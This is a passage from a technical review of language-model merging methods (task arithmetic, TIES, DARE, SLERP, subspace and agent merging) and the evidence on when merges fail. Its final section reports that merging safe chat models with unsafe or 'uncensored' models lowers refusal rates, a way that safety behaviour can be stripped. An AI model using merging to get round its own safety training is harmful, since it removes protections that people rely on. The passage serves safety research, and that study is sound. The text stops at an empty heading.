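Cheng and colleagues found a way to avoid using A's data, which computing the average seems to require. Each step of gradient descent changes a row of the weight matrix by a multiple of the input vector, so after many steps each row of the task vector τ_A is roughly a weighted sum of the inputs that A saw in training. Cheng and colleagues therefore use τ_A in place of the data. They prove an upper bound on their measure that uses the product (τ_m − τ_A)τ_Aᵀ, and they build a merging method on this bound.

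The argument requires a layer's inputs to stay nearly the same throughout fine-tuning. In a small CLIP model, the cosine similarity between a layer's inputs before and after fine-tuning was above 0.6 in most layers. Cheng and colleagues consider this highly consistent, though a cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees.

The cosine also loses information that the matrix product τ_Bτ_Aᵀ keeps. For one layer, the cosine's numerator is the sum of the product's diagonal entries, and positive and negative entries can cancel. Suppose τ_A raises both diagonal entries of a two-by-two matrix by 1, while τ_B raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Their cosine is zero, yet B's update changes the output for every nonzero input.

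Errors also build up from layer to layer. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the relative error under task arithmetic reached nearly 50% at the final output. Some of that error is dilution, because task arithmetic usually scales each task vector to well below full strength.

### When merging collapses

Weight-level measures should predict which merges fail if they capture what goes wrong in a merge. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. They fine-tuned eight language models, the largest with 14 billion weights, separately on each of eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They then merged the eight fine-tuned versions of each model using five methods. They also drew 25 random groups of eight from a public collection of LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B and merged each group.

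With plain averaging, the GLUE specialists lost 14% to 29% of their accuracy on average, depending on the model, but the losses varied widely by task. Averaging the Qwen2.5-7B specialists lowered accuracy at judging whether movie reviews are positive only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but lowered accuracy on WNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 78.9% to 19.7%. WNLI has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. The merged model must therefore have done something other than forget the task, such as reversing the answers or using another task's labels. Two thirds of the adapter groups had at least one task that lost more than 30%, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original specialists.

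Cao and colleagues conclude that such collapses depend on the combination of tasks and hardly at all on the merging method. In a standard statistical test on the GLUE results, the differences between tasks were far too large to be chance (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶), while the differences between methods were not significant (p = 0.575). The method may still matter, since the average loss for the Llama model with 3 billion weights was 17% with plain averaging and 57% with DARE, a method that deletes entries at random. But the results suggest that some tasks do badly under every method, and that switching methods is unlikely to help.

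To find out what predicts a bad merge, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists. They compared the losses with four weight-level measures: differences in magnitude, the share of sign conflicts, the magnitude of the conflicting entries, and cosine similarity. None correlated significantly with the losses under any of the five methods. They also measured the distance between the two specialists' last-layer hidden states (also called features) on the same 40 examples, five from each task. This distance correlated significantly with the losses for every method except DARE, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.006.

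However, the study covers only 28 pairs, so a correlation weaker than about 0.37 wouldn't count as significant, and the weight-level measures may still have some predictive value. The pairs also aren't independent, because each specialist appears in seven of them. WNLI had both unusual hidden states and very large losses in the eight-way merge, and a single task like that could account for much of the correlation.

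Cao and colleagues also used the hidden-state measure to choose which adapters to merge. In one group of eight, the worst-affected task had lost 70.8%. They tried two ways of replacing it with tasks whose hidden states were closer to the others', and the worst loss fell to 17.8% in one case and 19.1% in the other. This is encouraging, but removing the worst-affected task would probably have helped anyway.

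Their theoretical explanation begins with the two specialists whose hidden states are farthest apart. If that distance is Δ, no single model can be closer than Δ/2 to both, since the best it can do is sit halfway between them. Some specialist's hidden states must therefore be off by at least Δ²/4 in squared distance. Cao and colleagues also derive an upper limit: some weighted average of the specialists should keep the largest squared error to at most

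Δ² · d/(2(d + 1))

where d is the number of values in the hidden state (not the step between models from earlier). For large d this is about Δ²/2. (The paper's introduction describes this figure as a minimum, but the theorem proves it as a maximum for the best merge.)

This theory doesn't fully explain collapse. The lower limit applies to any single model, including one trained jointly on all the tasks, and joint training often works well, so a model can evidently have hidden states far from a specialist's and still give the right answers. The upper limit assumes that hidden states change linearly with the weights, but Dai and colleagues found that the outputs of complete language models almost never do. The upper limit also assumes that every weighted average of the specialists has a low training loss, which would rule out much of the collapse the theory is supposed to explain.

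The experiments still support testing models on shared inputs before merging them, and task-vector statistics can't replace these tests. The tests matter most when two deployments have learned contradictory answers to the same question, because the specialists' outputs on that question will differ even if their task vectors look unremarkable. A large difference in hidden states is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove a contradiction, since it could also come from something harmless, such as a different answer format.

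### Why the training method matters

The training method also affects how well specialists merge. Ren and colleagues trained specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following, either on example answers or by reinforcement learning, and averaged them in pairs. The table shows the average loss relative to the unmerged specialists.

| Base model | Loss after supervised training | Loss after reinforcement learning |
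| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 18.2% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Mistral Small 3, 24 billion weights | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a good merge. On logic puzzles, an additional task for the Llama model with 8 billion weights, averaging reduced the accuracy of the specialist trained with reinforcement learning from 85.2% to 37.8%, and that of the supervised specialist from 86.2% to 30.8%.

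Ren and colleagues found fewer sign conflicts among specialists trained by reinforcement learning than among those given supervised training, especially in the largest entries, where the sign-flipping experiment suggests that conflicts do the most harm. Reinforcement learning also produced much smaller updates. For mathematics, the task vector's length was 0.78, compared with 6.50 after supervised training. At equal curvature, this difference would make the λ² term about one seventieth as large.

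In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found an even larger contrast in a model with 1.5 billion weights, which they trained on mathematics, science, logic and coding with LoRA adapters. Supervised updates had an average length of 7.4 and changed 93% of the weights by more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning updates had an average length of about 0.03 and changed about 20% of the weights by more than that amount. The cosine similarity between updates for different tasks was at least 0.1 for supervised training and around 0.00001 for reinforcement learning.

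Some of the damage occurred during fine-tuning, before any merge. Zhu and colleagues found that supervised training on science raised the science score by 8.6 points but lowered accuracy on logic puzzles from 31% to 10%. Averaged over all four subjects, supervised training improved the target task by 4.0 points and lowered scores on the others by 5.1, while reinforcement learning improved the target by 6.8 points and the others by 2.3. A task vector that damages the base model's existing skills is likely to do the same in a merge, so testing each specialist on the other specialists' tasks is an easy first check.

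One plausible reason for the difference is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it wrote itself. These are already likely under its current weights, so smaller changes are enough. Ren and colleagues tested this by using ordinary supervised training on only the model's own correct answers. For mathematics, the update had a length of 2.36, much closer to that of reinforcement learning. The source of the answers seems to explain much of the gap in size.

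Reinforcement learning also slows down as the model succeeds more often. It weights each answer by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model is right with probability p, the average size of the advantage is at most √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when the model is right half the time and about 0.1 when it is right 99% of the time. Supervised training keeps pushing the model toward the exact wording of the example answers even when its own answers are already correct.

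Zhu and colleagues add a third reason, which applies to methods that sample a group of answers to each question and compare them. The advantages within a group sum to zero, so any change that would make all the answers more likely cancels out, and only the differences between better and worse answers affect the weights. Supervised training has no such cancellation, so it also teaches whatever the example answers have in common, such as style and format, and each specialist may learn a different style.

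The size of the benefit is uncertain because the training runs differed in other ways. Ren and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high for supervised training as for reinforcement learning, and higher learning rates tend to produce specialists that merge badly. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, coding and instruction data. If all the reinforcement-learning specialists started from that model, part of each skill was already in their shared weights, where averaging can't dilute it. The recovery rate would allow a fairer comparison, because it counts only the gains over the shared starting model.

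A company that wants to merge copies from different deployments would therefore benefit from knowing how each copy was trained. Training on corrections written by a customer's staff is closer to supervised fine-tuning, with larger updates and probably more interference. Copies trained through automatic grading of their own answers should merge more easily, but many things a hospital or bank would want to teach a model have no automatic grader.

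## TIES, DARE and other merging methods designed to reduce interference

Most merging methods developed since task arithmetic change the task vectors before adding them, for example by deleting entries that seem redundant or by removing sign conflicts. Several of these methods clearly beat task arithmetic in their original tests, which mostly used image models and small or early language models. On more recent language models, the gains are much less reliable, and the two best-known methods, TIES and DARE, often do no better than task arithmetic.

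### TIES

Yadav and colleagues, who blamed small redundant updates and sign conflicts for much of the damage in merging, designed TIES to remove both. The name stands for "trim, elect sign and merge", and the method has three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest entries regardless of sign, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining entries and take the sign of the total.
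3. Merge: for each weight, average only the entries that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros.

The result is a single merged task vector, which TIES multiplies by a coefficient λ and adds to the base model.

Suppose that two specialists, A and B, have only four weights each, and that trimming keeps three of the four entries.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
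| τ_A | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| τ_B | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| τ_A after trimming | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| τ_B after trimming | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | − | + | + |
| TIES | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Plain average | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At weights 3 and 4, only one specialist has an entry left after trimming, so its change goes into the merged model at full strength. A plain average would roughly halve it. Preventing this dilution is probably the most useful thing TIES does.

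At weight 1, the two specialists' changes have opposite signs. TIES discards B's −0.3 and keeps A's 0.9, while plain averaging gives 0.3. The TIES value is 1.2 away from the one B learned, compared with 0.6 under plain averaging and 0.3 in the base model. TIES therefore helps the specialist whose sign it keeps but can leave the other worse off than averaging would.

The vote also depends on the total size of the changes in each direction, regardless of how many specialists are on each side. If three specialists lower a weight by 0.1 each and a fourth raises it by 0.4, the total is +0.1, so the fourth specialist determines the sign. A supervised specialist, with its larger updates, would therefore determine the sign in most of its conflicts with one trained by reinforcement learning. If two deployments have taught their copies contradictory things, TIES will tend to favor the copy that changed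 more, and the size of the change has little to do with which copy is right.

Sign election may matter less when only two specialists are merged. If the largest 20% of entries kept from each task vector were in random positions, the two vectors would overlap at only 4% of the weights, and their signs would conflict at about half of those. Real task vectors probably overlap more than this, and conflicts become more common as specialists are added.

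In the original tests, TIES beat task arithmetic on every model when both methods were tuned on held-out data. The gain was 3.6 points for the language model T5-large (76.9 against 73.3), but only 0.7 points for the smaller T5-base. For two CLIP image models, it was 3.5 and 1.5 points. The merged models still did much worse than the specialists, which averaged 88.8 for T5-large. Yadav and colleagues also proposed keeping the top 20% and setting λ to 1 when no held-out data is available. With these settings, TIES beat task arithmetic on three of the four models but scored 3.5 points lower on T5-base.

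### DARE

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, short for "drop and rescale", which sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, an entry of 0.002 becomes zero nine times out of ten and 0.02 otherwise. Another merging method, such as task arithmetic or TIES, then combines the thinned task vectors.

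The rescaling preserves the expected update, since the expected value of an entry τ is

p · 0 + (1 − p) · τ/(1 − p) = τ

Each output of a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix is a sum of matrix entries, each multiplied by one input value, so the layer's expected output is also unchanged. Yu and colleagues prove only this, and they call the proof rough. It covers single layers with fixed inputs and gives no estimate of how far a particular random draw will be from the expected value.

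The random error is small when a layer adds up many contributions of similar size. If n contributions are equal, the typical error relative to their sum is √(p/((1 − p)n)). For a layer with 4,096 inputs, this is about 5% at p = 0.9 and 16% at p = 0.99. Real contributions have mixed signs and partly cancel, which makes the relative error larger. The decrease in error as n grows may partly explain why larger models can lose more entries. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the 70-billion-weight version of the mathematics model WizardMath still worked well without 99% of its task vector, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights did not.

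The tests also confirmed that rescaling is essential. After DARE deleted 90% of the entries, the internal features of the 7-billion-weight WizardMath had a cosine similarity to the original features of above 0.95 with rescaling, but only about 0.68 without it.

Rescaling works only with random deletion. When Yu and colleagues instead deleted the smallest 70% of entries, models with 7 billion weights scored 46.7% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. When they also rescaled the remaining entries, the score fell to 0.37%. The largest entries already make up most of the update, so enlarging them more than threefold makes the update far too big. In most comparisons, random deletion with rescaling also preserved a specialist's skill better than keeping only the largest entries, especially when few entries were left. This is evidence against trimming in TIES, since many small entries together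 evidently matter.

DARE fails when the weight changes are large. The programming model WizardCoder began as Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with 500 billion tokens of extra training on code. WizardCoder's weights usually differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues used Llama 2 as the base model and deleted 10% of the weight changes, WizardCoder's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, fell from 63.4% to zero. A specialist model that has trained for a long time in its own deployment might have the same problem.

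Yu and colleagues suggest that DARE reduces interference because the thinned task vectors rarely change the same weight. At p = 0.9, two specialists would both change only 1% of the weights. But each remaining change is ten times as large, and the curvature formula for interference suggests that DARE makes things worse on average. The formula's main interference term for specialist A is ½λ² τ_BᵀH_Aτ_B, where H_A describes how sharply A's loss curves. After random deletion and rescaling of τ_B, the expected value of τ_BᵀH_Aτ_B is

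τ_BᵀH_Aτ_B + (p/(1 − p)) · Σ (H_A)_ii (τ_B)_i²

The added sum can't be negative if A is at a minimum of its loss. Its multiplier is 1 when p = 0.5 and 9 when p = 0.9. DARE may still help, but any benefit would have to come from something the formula leaves out.

DARE's original merging results were mixed. Yu and colleagues merged three 13-billion-parameter models, fine-tuned separately for instruction following, mathematics and programming. Adding DARE to task arithmetic raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 18.3% to 23.2%, or eight more problems solved. It lowered the score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, from 58.5% to 56.5%. The programming results are hard to interpret because the programming model scored lower on HumanEval than the instruction-following model did.

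DARE produced its largest gains where TIES had performed poorly. When Yu and colleagues used TIES to merge the instruction and mathematics specialists, the resulting model scored 15.8% on GSM8K, and adding DARE raised this to 36.2%. Task arithmetic without DARE scored 66.3%, slightly better than the mathematics specialist.

### SLERP and subspace methods

The average of two vectors of equal length is shorter than either one unless they point in the same direction. SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, avoids this by moving along an arc instead of a straight line. It dates from 1985, when computer animators used it to rotate objects smoothly. If the angle between the vectors is Ω, the halfway point is their sum multiplied by 1/(2cos(Ω/2)). For perpendicular vectors, this factor is about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for a plain average.

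SLERP differs much from averaging only if the angle between the two vectors is large. Two complete fine-tuned models usually have nearly parallel weights, because most of each weight comes from the shared base model, so SLERP gives almost the same result as averaging. For two perpendicular task vectors of equal length, SLERP is the same as task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.71. This reduces dilution, but SLERP doesn't remove sign conflicts, and it combines only two models at a time.

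Subspace methods treat each layer's update as a matrix. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input and changes the output in one direction, with a strength that its singular value measures. Specialists can interfere when their strongest pieces respond to similar inputs. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* describes three methods that use this decomposition:

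- TSV-Merge keeps only the strongest pieces of each specialist's update, one quarter of them if there are four specialists. It then adjusts their directions so that all of them are perpendicular, and adds the pieces together.
- Iso-C adds up the task vectors and then makes every piece equally strong. Singular values of 8, 3 and 1 would all become 4. This prevents a few strong directions from dominating the merge.
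- Subspace Boosting works on the output of another merging method, such as task arithmetic or TIES. It raises the weakest singular values to a cutoff and leaves the strongest alone.

All three methods assume that the directions carry useful information about the specialists' skills. If the weak pieces are mostly noise, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting amplify that noise. TSV-Merge has to change the directions to make them perpendicular, which alters what the specialists learned, especially if their skills depend on similar inputs.

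### Automatic coefficient search

Other methods leave the task vectors unchanged and look for better coefficients. There are too many combinations of separate coefficients to try them all, so Bayesian optimization uses the scores of the combinations already tried to predict which is worth trying next. Yang and colleagues usually limited it to 50 tries.

Another option is to train the coefficients by gradient descent. The derivative of the loss with respect to λ_i is τ_i·∇L, so each step increases the coefficient of any task vector along which the loss decreases.

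AdaMerging and DivMerge choose merging coefficients without labeled examples. AdaMerging adjusts them to make the merged model's predictions more confident, while DivMerge adjusts them to bring its predictions closer to those of the specialist for each task. Yang and colleagues tested both on nine image tasks with a small CLIP model. With one coefficient per specialist, AdaMerging reached an average accuracy of 62.2% and DivMerge 65.4%. With separate coefficients for every layer, they reached 75.7% and 80.6%. The best coefficients evidently vary a great deal from layer to layer.

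It is less clear that AdaMerging would work for language models. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) left it out of its comparison, partly because rewarding confidence could make a language model overconfident and more likely to invent facts. DivMerge seems safer in this respect because it uses the specialist models as a target, but it can also copy their mistakes.

Coefficient search optimizes only for what its tests measure. If every test is about mathematics or medicine, the highest-scoring coefficients may weaken refusal, so some later methods include a safety score in the search. However, a search over a few coefficients is unlikely to overfit. When Yang and colleagues merged only two specialist image models and had very few examples, coefficient search did better than training the merged weights further.

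### Results on language models with distinct skills

He and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons of merging methods. Their eight base models were the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They fine-tuned each base model separately for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety, then merged the five specialists. The merged model's score is its performance in each area as a percentage of that area's specialist's, averaged over the five areas.

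Several methods in the comparison use data to decide what to keep. Fisher merging gives more weight to entries that strongly affect a specialist's predictions. RegMean chooses each merged layer so that its outputs are as close as possible to the specialists' outputs. Consensus task arithmetic deletes changes that matter to fewer than two specialists. Localize-and-Stitch trains a mask to select the entries each specialist needs, then averages the entries where these selections overlap. Its dataless version selects the largest entries.

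| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher merging | 0 | 83.0% |
| Plain average | 0 | 83.1% |
| DARE | 30 | 83.1% |
| TIES | 30 | 84.8% |
| RegMean | 5 | 86.9% |
| Task arithmetic | 10 | 87.2% |
| Consensus task arithmetic | 35 | 87.6% |
| Localize-and-Stitch, dataless | 5 | 89.1% |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 0 | 89.7% |

In tests by He and colleagues, DARE did no better than a plain average, despite 30 rounds of tuning, and did worse than task arithmetic on seven of the eight base models. They kept 10% to 30% of the entries, a range where the curvature formula predicts substantial extra damage. Yang and colleagues kept half the entries, and in their tests DARE did about as well as task arithmetic.

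Comparing TIES with dataless Localize-and-Stitch is useful because they are so similar. Both keep each specialist's largest entries and ignore the zeros when averaging. The main difference is that TIES deletes entries that lose the sign vote, while Localize-and-Stitch averages them with the rest. In the four-weight example, Localize-and-Stitch would give 0.3 at weight 1 instead of 0.9 and would otherwise match TIES. Localize-and-Stitch beat TIES on six of the eight base models and by 4.3 points on average, so sign election doesn't seem to help much and may do harm. However, the two methods were also tuned differently. Localize-and-Stitch could keep up to 50% of the entries and TIES only up to 30%.

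No method was reliably best. TIES came last on the pretrained 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with 61.7%, but first on the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with 98.6%.

The base model mattered more than the merging method. For the 3-billion-weight Llama model, the nine methods averaged about 69% when the specialists started from the pretrained version and 95% when they started from the instruction-tuned one. He and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning gives the specialists a longer shared training history and keeps them closer together. But the score also includes what the base model could already do, and an instruction-tuned model can do more. The recovery rate would separate these two explanations.

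Yang and colleagues compared four of the methods on models fine-tuned for medical diagnosis, sorting bank customers' questions, following instructions and judging usefulness. The table shows average scores after tuning a single shared coefficient, except in the second row, which gives the best result from several more thorough searches.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B |
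| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task arithmetic | 63.6 | 73.7 | 80.0 | 76.2 |
| Task arithmetic, thorough search | 70.2 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 77.2 |
| DARE | 63.9 | 72.3 | 79.9 | 77.1 |
| TIES | 50.1 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 58.2 |
| TSV-Merge | 69.4 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 79.8 |

TIES did 12 to 18 points worse than task arithmetic on every language model, but 1 to 5 points better on the image tasks in the same study. A likely reason is that TIES kept only 20% of the entries, and language models seem to spread what they learn over more of their weights. He and colleagues found that their larger models needed more than 10% of the entries, although earlier work had recommended 5% to 10%. The original evidence that 20% is enough came from specialist models whose training changed only a small set of added scaling factors, while Yang and colleagues trained every weight.

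TSV-Merge did better than task arithmetic on three of the four models when both used a single coefficient. When task arithmetic could use a separate coefficient for each specialist, it did better than TSV-Merge on all three Qwen3 models and worse on Llama. This comparison slightly favors task arithmetic, because Yang and colleagues report whichever search did best on the test questions. Even so, it suggests that better coefficients can achieve much of what the more complicated TSV-Merge does.

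Keeping fewer entries should at least protect the base model's other abilities. He and colleagues found that TIES and Localize-and-Stitch preserved general knowledge well, while DARE was less effective. The results of Yang and colleagues are less consistent. For Qwen3-1.7B, they tested programming, which none of the specialists had learned. The model merged with TIES solved 51.3% of the problems, about as many as the base model, while the one merged with task arithmetic solved only 21.7%. On mathematics, another skill that none of the specialists had learned, TIES scored 55.0% and task arithmetic 61.3%, both well below the base model's 73.7%. (The base model had a different prompt format, so these comparisons with it are rough.)

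### Results on models found online

Owners of separately deployed models can't expect them to have neatly separate skills. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* is closer to their situation. It used two Llama and two Qwen3 models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. The fine-tuned versions varied widely, and one had apparently learned to evaluate offers on the television show *Shark Tank*. Only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions did better than their base model on a set of 16 general benchmarks.

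For each base model, the researchers merged random groups of two, four, six, eight or ten versions, with 15 groups of each size, and also merged all twelve. They used the same groups for every method. The table gives the results for groups of ten, averaged over the four base models.

| Method | Merges that beat the base model | Average change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task arithmetic | 100% | +0.93 points |
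| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 98% | +0.89 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | 100% | +0.35 |
| TIES | 80% | +0.17 |
| Model Stock | 80% | +0.11 |
| TSV-Merge | 7% | −2.14 |
| Iso-C | 0% | −3.73 |

Model Stock moves only part of the way from the base model to the average of the specialists. The fraction it moves is t = N cos θ/(1 + (N − 1) cos θ), where N is the number of specialists and θ is the typical angle between their task vectors. For two specialists whose task vectors have a cosine of 0.06, t is only 0.11. Unrelated specialists usually have nearly perpendicular task vectors, so merging them with Model Stock mostly reproduces the base model.

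The study also measured each merged model's distance from its base model, defined as the length of the total weight change. This distance was generally below 50 for task arithmetic, TIES, Model Stock and the versions with Subspace Boosting. For TSV-Merge and Iso-C, it was often between 100 and 300 in the smaller Llama and Qwen3 models, and above 300 in the two larger models. The methods that moved the weights furthest also performed worst. The study concludes that these methods push the model out of the region around the base model where its abilities remain intact.

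This is probably right, but it may reflect the coefficients more than the methods. For task arithmetic, the software averaged the task vectors, while Iso-C seems to have started from their undivided sum. With twelve task vectors, the sum is twelve times as long as the average. Making all the singular values equal can't lengthen an update, so the extra distance must have come from somewhere else. TSV-Merge also adds its pieces without dividing by the number of specialists. Iso-C and TSV-Merge both used λ = 1, and a smaller coefficient might have avoided much of the loss.

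The researchers did vary λ for task arithmetic and TIES. When task vectors were averaged, task arithmetic performed about equally well for any λ from 0.1 to 1.9 and got worse only at an extreme value of 10. When they were summed instead, accuracy fell quickly as λ increased. The researchers explain that the task vectors were nearly perpendicular and largely canceled out when averaged, so scaling the small result made little difference. TIES has less of this cancellation because it deletes small entries and entries with the wrong sign. Its accuracy fell steadily as λ rose, so they set λ to 0.1. That is a tenth of the value in Yadav and colleagues' fixed settings, and too small for TIES to help or harm much.

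These results therefore support small updates more than they support task arithmetic itself. Averaging ten specialists dilutes each one's update so much that most of what it learned is lost. A company that only wants a slightly better general model could accept this, but one that wants to keep what ten deployments learned couldn't.

In a smaller experiment, the same researchers merged three mathematics and three medical specialists for each of two Qwen3 models. With most methods, the merge of all six did about as well in each field as the merge of that field's three specialists. They conclude that clearly separate skills combine with little interference. This may be true, but the experiment doesn't compare the merged models with the original specialists. If averaging three specialists had diluted most of their skills, adding three more would make little difference.

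### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, for example by running code or calling other software. Training one agent for many tasks by reinforcement learning is difficult because the developer has to run the environments for all the tasks at once. Training separate agents and merging them avoids having to do this.

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, argue that standard merging methods are badly suited to agents trained with reinforcement learning. They examined three agents that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Counting only weights that had moved by more than 0.00001, they found that 3.2% had changed in the coding agent, 46.2% in the agent for using software tools, and 54.3% in the agent for handling long texts. Many of these weights had changed in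 only one of the three agents.

Averaging the three agents cuts each change unique to one agent to a third of its size, which Yuan, Shi and colleagues call signal dilution. To test its effect, they added only one agent's unique changes to the base model. The result was much better at that agent's own tasks and about as good as before at the others. When they reduced the changes to a third of their size, performance on the agent's own tasks dropped sharply. This fits the earlier finding that specialists trained by reinforcement learning interfere relatively little. If there is little interference, dilution probably causes most of the remaining loss.

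Their method, Reinforced Agent Merging, treats each weight according to how many agents changed it:

- If no agent changed the weight, it keeps its value from the base model.
- If one agent changed it, the method keeps the full change and multiplies it by a factor of at least 1.
- If several agents changed it, the method averages their changes.

The factor for agent t is 1 + r·min(ρ_t, α), where ρ_t is the number of changes the agent shares with others divided by the number unique to it, and r and α are constants. The factor is meant to make up for what an agent loses when the method averages its shared changes, and α keeps it from becoming too large. Only 6.3% of the coding agent's changes were unique, so its ρ is about 15, while the long-text agent's ρ is about 1.1.

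Yuan, Shi and colleagues tested two versions of the method on 12 tasks in coding, tool use and long-text memory. Between them, the two versions had the best average and the best result on nine tasks, ahead of other merging methods and the original agents. The result is strong, but the three agents had distinct skills, which makes merging easier.

The gain is more convincing than the explanation for it. Yuan, Shi and colleagues write that existing methods effectively divide changes unique to one model by the number of models, but TIES does not. It ignores zeros when it averages, so a unique change that survives trimming stays at full strength until the final coefficient is applied. Trimming may be the bigger problem for these agents, because keeping the largest 20% of entries would preserve every change in the coding agent but only about 37% of those in the long-text agent.

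Reinforced Agent Merging has a related weakness because it ignores the size of changes. If one agent changes a weight by 0.001 and another changes it by 0.00002, the method treats the change as shared and cuts the larger one roughly in half. The multiplying factor also relies on shared and unique changes being equally important on average. This matters most for the coding agent, because enlarging 6% of its changes has to make up for averaging the other 94%. When two agents move the same weight in opposite directions, the method averages the changes, so they still cancel.

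## What happens to safety when one of the merged models is unsafe

A merged model can do well on skill tests even though it has lost much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The risk is most obvious when one of the original models already complies with such requests, because the merged model may take on that behavior along with the skill. Experiments confirm this, and some merged models were less safe than every model that went into them.

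### Merging a safe chat model with an unsafe specialist

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first paper to measure how merging affects safety. Its experiments used public models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Two were general chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The others were specialists: MAmmoTH2 for science and mathematics, WizardMath for mathematics, and OpenBioLLM for biology and medicine.

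Each model responded to 1,733 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection. Llama Guard 2, a classifier trained to detect harmful content, then labeled each response safe or unsafe. The safety score is the percentage labeled safe, which is 100 minus the attack success rate. The test is static, with one response to each prompt.

Hammoud and colleagues merged each chat model with a specialist using TIES, DARE combined with TIES, and SLERP. They tried about ten settings for each method and kept the one with the best accuracy in the specialist's field, regardless of safety. The table shows the safety scores of the merged models and their parents (the models that went into each merge).

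| Parents | Chat model | Specialist | TIES | DARE with TIES | SLERP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral and MAmmoTH2 | 91.5 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama and OpenBioLLM | 97.9 | 48.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 82.3 |

Merging Mistral with MAmmoTH2 using TIES modestly raised accuracy on science and mathematics questions, from Mistral's 49.6% to 53.7%, but MAmmoTH2 alone reached 53.1%. The safety score fell by almost 19 points.

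The scores may be somewhat too low overall. Ma and colleagues checked a later version of the judge, Llama Guard 3, against their own labels and found that it agreed with them only moderately and tended to flag harmless responses. Such errors matter less when the differences between models are large.

### Inheritance or loss

All six merged models scored between their parents. The simplest explanation is inheritance, where the merged model complies with requests that the unsafe parent also complied with. The alternative is loss, where merging destroys refusals that every parent had. Telling these apart requires comparing the models' responses prompt by prompt, but Hammoud and colleagues report only total scores. Inheritance alone could explain those totals. MAmmoTH2 gave unsafe responses to 35.2% of the prompts and the TIES merge to 27.3%, so the merged model may have failed only where MAmmoTH2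 did.

Ma and colleagues offer stronger evidence of inheritance, because they varied the merge coefficient. They took public "uncensored" models, whose makers had removed the models' tendency to refuse requests, and added their task vectors to the corresponding chat models with coefficients from 0.2 to 1. The attack success rate rose steadily with the coefficient, from 20% to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 17% to 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. Results from the four merging methods they tried differed by at most 3.5 percentage points. Under task arithmetic, a coefficient of 1 reproduces the uncensored model, so the merged models' behavior seems to have shifted gradually from that of the chat model to that of the uncensored model.

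Unlike models whose refusals have been removed, the unsafe specialists that Hammoud and colleagues used may never have learned many refusals. In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the pretrained Mistral 7B, rather than its chat version, on 10 million questions and answers collected from the web. OpenBioLLM's Hugging Face page, *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 8B*, also lists a pretrained model, Llama 3, as its starting point.

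This changes what the merge does. Hammoud and colleagues treat the chat model as the base model and add λ times the difference between the specialist and the chat model. But the real common ancestor is the pretrained model. If θ_base stands for its weights, and τ_chat and τ_math are the task vectors of the chat model and MAmmoTH2, their merge works out as

θ_merged = θ_base + (1 − λ)τ_chat + λτ_math

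Refusal is part of τ_chat. If both models started from exactly the same pretrained version and the merging method deletes no entries, the merge multiplies τ_chat by 1 − λ. At least some of the fall in safety therefore comes from this dilution, and interference from τ_math may add to it.

### Merged models that are less safe than every parent

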